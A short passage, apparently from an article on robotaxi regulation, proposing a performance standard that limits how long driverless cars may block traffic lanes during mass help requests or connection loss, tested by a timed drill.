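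A performance standard could meet both concerns. The state might require that no robotaxi stand in a traffic lane for more than ten minutes, even if half the fleet sends requests for help at once or loses its connection. Each company could choose its own mix of operators, software and technicians to meet the standard. Koopman says regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, and a drill would provide some of that proof. On a quiet night, the company could have several hundred empty cars send requests for help within a few minutes, then cut the connection to a hundred more, while city officials timed how long the lanes stayed blocked.
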